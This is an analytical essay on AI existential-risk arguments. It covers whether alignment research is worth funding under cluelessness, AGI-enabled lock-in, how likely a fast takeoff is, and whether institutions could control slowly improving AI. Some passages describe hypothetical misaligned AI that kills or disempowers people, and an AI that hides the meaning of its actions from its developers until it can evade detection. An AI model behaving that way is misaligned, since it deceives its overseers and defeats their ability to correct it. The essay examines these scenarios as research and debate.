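Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Alexander, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, accused Cowen of the fallacy in the title, which is to argue that because we have no idea how a situation could go, it will be fine. Cowen never stated the argument that directly, so Alexander looked for a better one in Cowen's post and tested three readings.

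Cowen might mean that hardly anything ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so we should assume the risk is low until we have strong evidence otherwise. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and nobody would feel safe just because no starship has killed us before.

Alexander also shows that the base rate for extinction depends on the comparison. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, so that rate is about 0 percent. But by his count, a species in the human family tree has about a dozen times given rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which puts the rate near 100 percent. The count is shaky, since some of the earlier species may have gradually turned into the later ones. Alexander needs it only to show that people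 have to argue for their choice of comparison, and Cowen gives no argument for comparing a machine smarter than people to the printing press. The reply therefore succeeds against Cowen's post, although another critic could supply the missing argument.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1 percent. This reading is closest to his words, because he calls extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future". Alexander refutes this argument. By the same reasoning, anyone could make the starship safer by thinking of additional harmless reasons for its visit, such as missionary work or a stop to buy uranium. The number of scenarios on a list depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, and it has no bearing on how likely each one is.

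On the last reading, a scenario has zero probability if nobody can prove it. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. He is right that this is bad reasoning, but Cowen probably doesn't reason this way, since he calls extinction a possibility.

Alexander's own rule has a problem too, because the probability it gives depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone with a different number has to present a specific case. "AI kills everyone" gets 50 percent if the only other option is "AI does not kill everyone", but it gets a third if we list three outcomes, in which people die out, survive without power or stay in charge.

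The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a similar example in *Cluelessness* (2016). Someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single color. The chance of a red cover seems to be 50 percent if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if the options are n different colors. So radical uncertainty doesn't justify 50 percent any more than it justifies a low probability.

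Alexander's remaining complaint is that Cowen never says how distant a "distant possibility" is. The distance matters quite a lot to someone deciding what to fund.

### What the decision depends on

A donor who is choosing between alignment research and some other project doesn't need a description of the good outcome. What matters is how much the research changes the probability of reaching it. Let Δp be that change, V the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one, and B the value of the best other use of the money. The research is the better choice if

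Δp × V > B.

Suppose, for illustration, that the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad outcome 0. If the research raises the probability of the good outcome by 0.001, say from 0.700 to 0.701, it is worth 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. If the best other use of the money is worth 0.0003, the research is worth more than three times as much. The donor can work this out without knowing how the economy would run in the good outcome or what people would do all day. The answer is the same if the probability rises from 0.200 to 0.201.

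The overall level of risk does matter if the research removes a fixed share of it, say 3 percent. If the risk of disaster is 33 percent, as Alexander thinks, the research adds about 0.01 to the probability of the good outcome. If the risk is 5 to 10 percent, the median AI researcher's estimate in a survey Alexander cites, the research adds 0.0015 to 0.003. At 1 percent it adds 0.0003, which is as much as the other use of the money is worth. On these figures, someone who shares most of Cowen's doubts about doom should still fund the research, unless "distant" means less than 1 percent.

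Premise 2 is false as it stands, because people can usefully change the odds of an outcome that they can't describe. A critic can repair it by arguing that Δp is unpredictable too. If nobody knows what follows a singularity, perhaps nobody knows whether the research makes a good outcome more likely or less. Amodei raised this kind of worry in 2011, remarking that people might set off the bomb by trying to defuse it.

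### Cluelessness

Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. He argued that people don't know most of the consequences of anything they do, so consequentialism can't guide them.

Greaves thinks much of this ignorance is harmless. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You delay other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are conceived, so everything those children do is partly a result of your stopping. These effects are unlikely to cancel out. If there are 10,000 of them, each as large as the direct benefit and equally likely to be good or bad, their total will on average be about 80 times the direct benefit in either direction (the average size of the total grows with the square root of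 the number of effects).

But these unforeseeable effects give you no reason to walk past the old lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the direct benefit determines whether you should help. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post named after Lenman's paper, also argues that unforeseeable effects don't change ordinary expected-value verdicts, even when the stakes are high.

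This reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when no evidence favors one over another. The book example shows that the rule can't hold in every case. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be true, though nobody has yet worked out how to state it. Mason (2004) concedes in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that the principle has no independent defense, but argues that practical rationality would collapse without it.

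Greaves is more worried about cases where people have specific reasons on both sides, the reasons differ in kind, and nobody knows how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably also changes population size for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they don't mirror each other like the stories about the old lady. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that even her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

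Alignment research looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It could prevent AI from pursuing goals that are bad for people. But methods that make AI follow instructions also make it more useful, which may speed up its development. These methods may also give developers false confidence, and they could help a dictator build an army that never disobeys. There is no agreed method for weighing these effects against one another.

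Suppose the donor can say only that Δp is between −0.0005 and 0.002. If a good outcome is still worth 1, the research could do more harm than good, or it could do nearly seven times as much good as the alternative, which is worth 0.0003.

A donor who follows a best-guess rule assigns probabilities to the possible values and acts on the average. If the donor treats every value in the range as equally likely, the average is 0.00075, so the donor funds the research. A different guess could change the decision. For example, a donor who considers only the two ends of the range should fund the research if the upper end gets more than 32 percent of the weight. But the evidence may not show whether the right weight is 25 percent or 40 percent.

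Some philosophers therefore think that the donor should have imprecise probabilities, meaning a whole set of probability estimates with no favorite among them. The set works like a committee whose members all have reasonable views and can't outvote one another. Greaves compares three rules for acting on such a set:

- On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every estimate. The research is better at the top of the range and the alternative is better at the bottom, so both are permissible.
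- On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any estimate. Neither choice passes, and the donor faces a dilemma.
- On the supervaluational rule, an option's status is indeterminate when the estimates disagree about it. There is then no fact about whether the donor may fund the research, and none about the alternative either.

Greaves tentatively prefers the supervaluational rule because it best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. They differ from a choice between two equally good options, where a slight improvement to either one would settle the choice. Raising the value of the alternative from 0.0003 to 0.0004 doesn't settle whether to choose it over the research, because 0.0004 is still well inside the range for the research.

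None of these rules supports premise 2, since none of them allows the alternative while ruling out the research. But they do weaken the positive case. A defender who accepts imprecise probabilities can no longer say that the donor *ought* to fund the research, unless evidence raises the bottom of the range above 0.0003.

The critic's conclusion would follow if the donor used a more cautious rule and judged each option by its worst case, because the alternative's 0.0003 is better than −0.0005. But someone who always followed this rule would reject almost anything that might backfire, including most medical treatment. The comparison also assumes that the alternative can't backfire.

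### Whether other projects escape the doubt

That assumption is hard to defend. If the alternative is bednets, their value of 0.0003 includes only the direct benefit. If the effects on population could add or subtract up to 0.001, the value of the bednets lies between −0.0007 and 0.0013, and their worst case is worse than that of the research. A critic who appeals to cluelessness to move money from alignment to malaria has to explain why cluelessness applies to alignment but not to malaria.

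Greaves finds the same structure in government decisions about going to war or raising taxes for schools, and in personal decisions about which job to take, whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine. Most people make these choices somewhat arbitrarily, without worrying much about it. Greaves thinks that someone who couldn't act whenever the arguments were inconclusive would have something close to a mental illness. She concludes that either giving in to cluelessness about charity is a similar mistake, or her account has missed what makes cluelessness feel so serious there.

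This is a strong argument against treating alignment research as a special case, but it doesn't show that the research helps. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown replies to Lenman more constructively, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. Testing a dangerous machine before relying on it is plausibly one such pattern, but it's less clear that the same is true of publishing every method that makes AI more capable in the hope that some also make it safer.

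The critic could also set aside the distant future and count only what happens within a lifetime or so. Cowen made a similar argument in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), long before his post on AI. He argued that some short-run benefits are large enough to be worth pursuing even if our estimates of the long run are extremely uncertain. He added that the argument from cluelessness works only if we have no idea about the major consequences of our actions, so even a slight idea about some of them weakens it.

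Bednets have an obvious short-run benefit, but alignment research may have one too. If advanced AI arrives within a few decades, most of the people it could kill are already alive. About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of their deaths by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, it would need $40 million to save as many, and the research is the better choice if it can achieve the same reduction for less. This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. The case for the research still requires some confidence that it lowers the risk, but engineers and doctors often make similar judgments about near-term risks.

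### Whether influence lasts

Many supporters of alignment research do care about people not yet born, and their case depends on how long the research's effects last. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an act fade like ripples on a pond, so we can usually ignore the distant ones. Greaves rejects this because the effects of helping the old lady grow as each generation passes them on. But those effects are random from our point of view, and the effects that people can predict and aim for may still fade.

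Suppose a push in a good direction keeps 90 percent of its strength from one period to the next. After 50 periods, about 0.5 percent of its original strength is left (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). If it keeps 99.9 percent per period, about 95 percent is left. The total effect over all future periods is 10 times the first period's effect at 90 percent persistence, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and 1,000 times at 99.9 percent. A small disagreement about persistence can therefore matter more than a large one about Δp.

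History suggests that few deliberate attempts to shape the future have lasting effects. Rulers die, their children want different things, and rivals or new technologies overturn what they built. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. He thinks advanced AI could remove many of the causes of past change.

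His argument draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay the same. If it became clear this century which country would dominate the world, that could count as lock-in even if the country's government later changed a great deal.

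They describe how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI control over the police and the army, or make sure every military and police robot obeyed the same rules. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy it. As the working AGIs learned and changed, the power would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

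Other technologies could have a similar effect. Rulers might live indefinitely, either as digital minds or through medicine, and people might be able to choose the values of the next generation. A world that had already made every important discovery would have no new inventions to upset it. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, whoever settles it could keep it forever.

MacAskill adds that a group doesn't need permanent control at the start. It might first secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of losing power at each stage. Its chance of getting through ten stages, which cover 10,230 years, is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. If the chance of losing power also halves at each stage, the group has about a 90 percent chance of never losing it. If instead it faces a 5 percent risk every decade,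 it will almost certainly fall within a thousand years (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). So the argument depends on whether rulers can keep making themselves safer, and we can't settle that from historical examples of people who wanted to stay in power.

There are other reasons to doubt that lock-in will happen. The plan for the constitution works only if someone can align an AGI with a complicated document and verify that they have succeeded, which nobody yet knows how to do for systems much smarter than people. Rival powers might prevent any one group from gaining control, though MacAskill thinks they could lock in a treaty by similar means. A ruler might also choose to give up power. MacAskill himself isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which would leave about two-thirds of it. Technology may also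 move too fast for people to think such choices through. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* warns of a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, and argues that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

Even a modest chance of lock-in greatly increases how much influence we can expect to last. Suppose a push made now has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent and a 90 percent chance of losing 10 percent of its strength each period. Its expected strength after 50 periods is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 ≈ 0.105, about 20 times what it would be without the chance of lock-in. But a push in the wrong direction would last just as long. The possibility of lock-in therefore makes alignment research more important, but it isn't evidence that the research will have good effects. Many people would dread the plan to use alignment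 to make a constitution permanent.

MacAskill thinks people exaggerate how special extinction is when they respond that only its effects are both lasting and predictable. He gives a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also gives around a 50 percent chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space. If both chances are 50 percent and independent, that part of space stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75 percent less in the long run than it first seems.

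AI takeover is an even harder case for someone who thinks the quality of future civilizations can't be predicted. An AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build its own civilization, so calling the takeover a long-run disaster requires judging that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgment while refusing to compare, say, a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. One could answer that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI's, but he thinks human futures also vary enormously in value. Anyone who claims that alignment research has benefits beyond the transition therefore has to defend a view about which civilizations are better. Someone who declines to take such a view can still care about the people a misaligned AI might kill during the transition.

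## Estimate how likely a fast takeoff is

Testing premise 5, that a fast takeoff is unlikely, requires deciding what counts as fast. A time span such as "hours to months" is hard to apply because, as AI Impacts notes, the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

### Measuring takeoff by world output

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested defining takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be extraordinary.

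Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people usually build a worse version of something before they build a good one, and he thought a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky rejected the second claim in a line-by-line reply (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He also thought bureaucracy would keep weaker AI from affecting world output much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if most of the delay comes afterwards. He expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly.

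Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers do try to make each AI system useful. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still produced a small change in design that brought a very wide range of new abilities, so AI developers might find such a change too.

We can check part of this dispute because companies now sell weaker AI. So far it seems to have had little effect on output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This fits what Yudkowsky expected about adoption, but it isn't evidence that a sudden leap in ability is coming.

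*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that slow adoption can also make a gradual takeoff count as fast on Christiano's criterion. Suppose AI produces 1 percent of world output and its output doubles every six months, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. If total output starts at 100, it reaches about 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year. But if the same trends held in the year before the example starts, output grew by only about 79 percent over the four years before that doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as fast, although the AI part of the economy grew at the same rate throughout.

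Christiano's criterion mainly measures how early AI affects the economy. How long people would have to study AI during a takeoff matters more for this dispute. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, notes that people had been calling this kind of view "slow takeoff".

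### Three feedback loops

The length of a takeoff depends on which part of AI development AI speeds up. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips and chip factories. They expect AI to automate these in that order, so each kind of explosion adds a loop to the one before.

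| Explosion | Loops involved | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months to produce the new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% |

These percentages apply once AI has automated the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The full-stack figure is high because, if robots can build robots and everything robots need, doubling the number of robots doubles how fast they can build more, and any improvement in their design makes the growth accelerate.

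The kinds of intelligence explosion most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. Only the software kind could plausibly happen within a few months, so the chance of a fast takeoff depends mostly on the software row. The slower kinds are worth taking seriously even if software alone won't be enough to cause an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. That would be an intelligence explosion with a slow takeoff.

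### When the software loop accelerates

A simple growth model shows what the 50 percent is about. Let A be the level of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Up to a constant, software grows at the rate

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent β is above 0 if improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

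Now suppose AI does all the research, so that E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of software multiplies the time to the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93 times as long as the one before, so after ten doublings they take half as long. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^(0.15) ≈ 1.11 times as long as the one before, so after ten doublings they take 2.8 times as long.

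But r alone doesn't determine how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, then take about 7.5 months if r is 1.2 and about 17 months if r is 0.8. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that software has recently doubled every three months. At that rate, ten doublings would take two and a half years. So if automation gives research a large enough initial boost, progress could be much faster than it has been recently, even while it is slowing down.

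### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history because it is also the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that the evidence is consistent with the feedback loop overcoming diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

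They start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They raise this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then to 4 because developers keep improving models after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because their scenario has no growth in processing power for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns probably get worse over time.

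The result is barely above the threshold, and several of these steps are guesses. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, for example, the estimate would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58 percent of it above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also found that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1. They warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are poor.

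Davidson and Houlden also estimate how dramatic the explosion would be. They imagine AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They think this would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. They give about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would then fit into one year or less, and about 40 percent that it would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the figures are about 20 percent and 10 percent. (For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.)

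They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after software has improved roughly fiftyfold, so progress accelerates, but only for a fairly short time.

### The dispute over compute

Automated researchers would need compute to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips as easily as software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If experiments limit progress, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

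Davidson and Houlden assume that labor can partly replace compute. In their model, research effort is L^α · C^(1−α), where L is labor, C is compute and α is about 0.5. If compute stays fixed, r becomes λα/β. In the first example above, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, this lowers r from 1.2 to 0.6, so each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. (Their own median of 1.2 already allows for fixed compute.)

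Compute could limit progress more than their formula implies. Under the formula, 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast would make progress about 15 times as fast. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test and all the compute is already in use, the extra researchers would add almost nothing.

Compute could also matter less. AI 2027, a detailed forecast of AI development, reports interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40 percent. With α at 0.5, the slowdown would be 68 percent. Researchers with less compute can run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully, and AIs doing research could do the same. But the interviewed researchers were guessing about a situation they were not in. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate from company data how well labor replaces compute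 was inconclusive.

They also raise the problem that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, a company that stops adding chips will eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms. The pattern may instead exist because companies kept adding chips and so looked for methods that suit large runs.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

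The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case for premise 5 in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Riley Harris summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI would become many times more intelligent than the smartest human within months or years. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow down.

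One argument against a fast takeoff is that good ideas get harder to find. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept putting more money and people into chip research, whose productivity fell 18-fold over that period by one leading estimate. In the growth model, this fall shows only that β is above 0, while acceleration depends on how β compares with λ. Moore's law means about 21.5 doublings over the period. If the pace held steady despite the fall in productivity, research effort must have risen 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

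Davidson and colleagues also find about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. Thorstad's example therefore suggests that chip progress would accelerate if AI could supply all the research effort. At first, AI would supply only the thinking, and much of the historical effort went into equipment, so the relevant figure is lower than five, though it would have to be much lower to fall below 1.

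Thorstad also argues that large improvements in hardware bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI system will get smarter at an ever faster rate. It is a weaker objection to the growth model, because twice as much computing power can also run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if none is smarter.

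He argues that AI progress depends on many components, and that the slowest can become a bottleneck for the rest. A commenter on Harris's summary replied that developers can often work around a shortage, for example by using more compute to generate data when data runs out. Another commenter asked why bottlenecks hadn't prevented superhuman performance at chess. Neither reply shows that developers can work around every bottleneck, and the dispute over compute concerns one they may not be able to avoid.

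*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the bottleneck argument more precise with simulations of agents that look for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. A smarter agent chooses better hypotheses but can't test them faster. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, where each test was slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. The limit partly follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, which excludes inventing quicker tests. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most software research. The simulations are therefore better evidence against a sudden revolution in biology or manufacturing than against a software explosion.

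Thorstad's case is stronger when he examines the arguments for a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more intelligent than the average person, could design far better machines. Thorstad objects that this shows at most that the relation holds at one point, whereas the hypothesis needs it to keep holding as intelligence increases. He also shows that Bostrom was wrong to think hardware had kept improving under roughly constant design effort.

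These objections defeat the claim that an explosion must continue without limit, but a fast takeoff only needs r to stay above 1 for a while, and may not need that at all if the initial boost is large. One of Thorstad's defenders wrote in the comments that Thorstad's paper treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and that he is asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. That demand is reasonable and supports a low starting probability, but not a negligible one, especially now that researchers can begin to measure the feedback loop directly.

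### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more people or training compute. They multiply three quantities together, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

- The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.
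- The second quantity is how much research productivity rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models on a common scale.
- The third is how many points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate 6.5.

The product is above 1 if the second quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

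The best available estimate is that engineers become about 9 percent more productive for each point a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. The comparison is loose because the engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point.

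So the loop doesn't seem to be self-sustaining yet, but small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, because earlier models were too weak to help much, the gain per point would be 4^(1/8) − 1, or about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. In a 2026 note for the AI evaluation organization METR, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

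The calculation also describes a period when people still do much of the research, whereas Davidson and Houlden's r applies after AI has taken over that work. The loop could therefore be weak today and strong later, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

The AI companies' own reports suggest the same. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal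 coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in impressive results, and most measure activity rather than progress. An engineer who writes eight times as much code doesn't make AI improve eight times as fast if experiments take as long as before. AI might also improve only the parts of the process that it is good at. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computing power. Reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress then depends on the other. They expect such growth spurts, and they think AI progress may accelerate in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, well before it does elsewhere.

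Opposition outside the laboratories could also slow AI progress. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasters have given different probabilities, partly because they were answering different questions. In August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) gave a median of 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast is about automation, which could happen without much acceleration.

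### How unlikely is unlikely?

Davidson and Houlden's figures are a reasonable starting point, but they apply only once AI has automated AI research, and they assume that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks. If there is a 50 percent chance that such human obstacles prevent a rapid acceleration, the chance of three years of progress in four months falls from 40 to 20 percent, and the chance of ten years in four months from 10 to 5 percent. If one project leaves everyone else behind in a quarter of those cases, the chance of foom is about 1 to 5 percent.

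The 50 percent and the quarter are illustrations, and someone who gives more weight to compute bottlenecks could reasonably halve the results. But bringing the chance of a takeoff within months close to zero would take much stronger evidence than anyone has. Premise 5 is therefore probably true in its weak sense, "less likely than not", but the evidence doesn't support the stronger sense that the argument against the research depends on.

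### A slow takeoff is easier to predict

The more confident a critic is in premise 5, the harder it is to defend premise 1, that nobody can predict what follows a singularity. If developers train a new generation of AI every three months, a ten-year takeoff includes about 40 generations, while a four-month takeoff includes one or two. In a long takeoff, forecasters can predict each generation from the last, see where they went wrong and try again. In a short one, they have to predict systems far beyond human ability from systems at about human level, with almost no chance to check their methods. Vinge compared a change lasting a month or two with the rise of humankind, and the comparison is much less convincing for a change that takes decades.

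Suppose a common training method gives AI systems a goal that their developers didn't intend, and each generation has a 10 percent chance of visibly showing it. The developers would have about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one sign over 40 generations (1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 0.985), but only a 19 percent chance over two. Knowing an AI's goal also makes the results of its actions predictable, as in the chess example, so these extra observations give forecasters the information they most need.

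This calculation assumes that each generation is an independent test. In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky described an AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions and would therefore do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. If every generation behaved like that, 40 observations might be little better as evidence than one. But a critic who relies on this possibility claims that misaligned AI would be dangerous even in a slow takeoff, which contradicts premise 4. The critic could instead defend premise 1 by arguing that takeoff will be too sudden for anyone to learn from it, but would then have to give up premise 5.

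## Check whether ordinary institutions would control AI that improves slowly

Robin Hanson is the most serious defender of premise 4, that friendly AI research matters only if there is a fast takeoff. He wrote in 2017 that foom (a fast takeoff) was still "the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now". He thought that without foom, law, markets and politics would probably protect the public well enough.

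### Hanson's comparison with organizations

Hanson separates the people who build an AI system from everyone else. The builders should worry about losing control of it, because they could lose their investment and face lawsuits or retaliation. He compares everyone else to people who live near a large bank. The bank is much more powerful than any individual and, in his view, smarter too. But its neighbors don't study how it manages its staff, because its owners already have good reasons to manage it well.

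The neighbors can also control the bank without approving its actions in advance or knowing its managers' motives. If it cheats people, they can sue it or move their money to a competitor. People who lost nothing may shun it too, and political coalitions may exclude it. Hanson admits that such methods sometimes fail, as in wars, revolutions, theft and lies. Still, no organization has destroyed the world, and small ones thrive without larger ones absorbing them by force. He sees no clear reason why these methods would stop working when organizations run on AI.

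A fast takeoff ("foom") is an exception because it could produce an AI more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which could ignore courts and competitors. People's safety might then depend on how its builders originally designed it.

Hanson allows that outsiders might have one other reason to care, if they want the present generation to control all future ones. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to the next. Older people can usually save enough for a comfortable retirement, but they no longer rule, and wills and contracts haven't prevented this. Hanson thinks it would be very hard to stop more capable descendants, biological or artificial, from taking over in the same way, and he doubts it would be worth doing.

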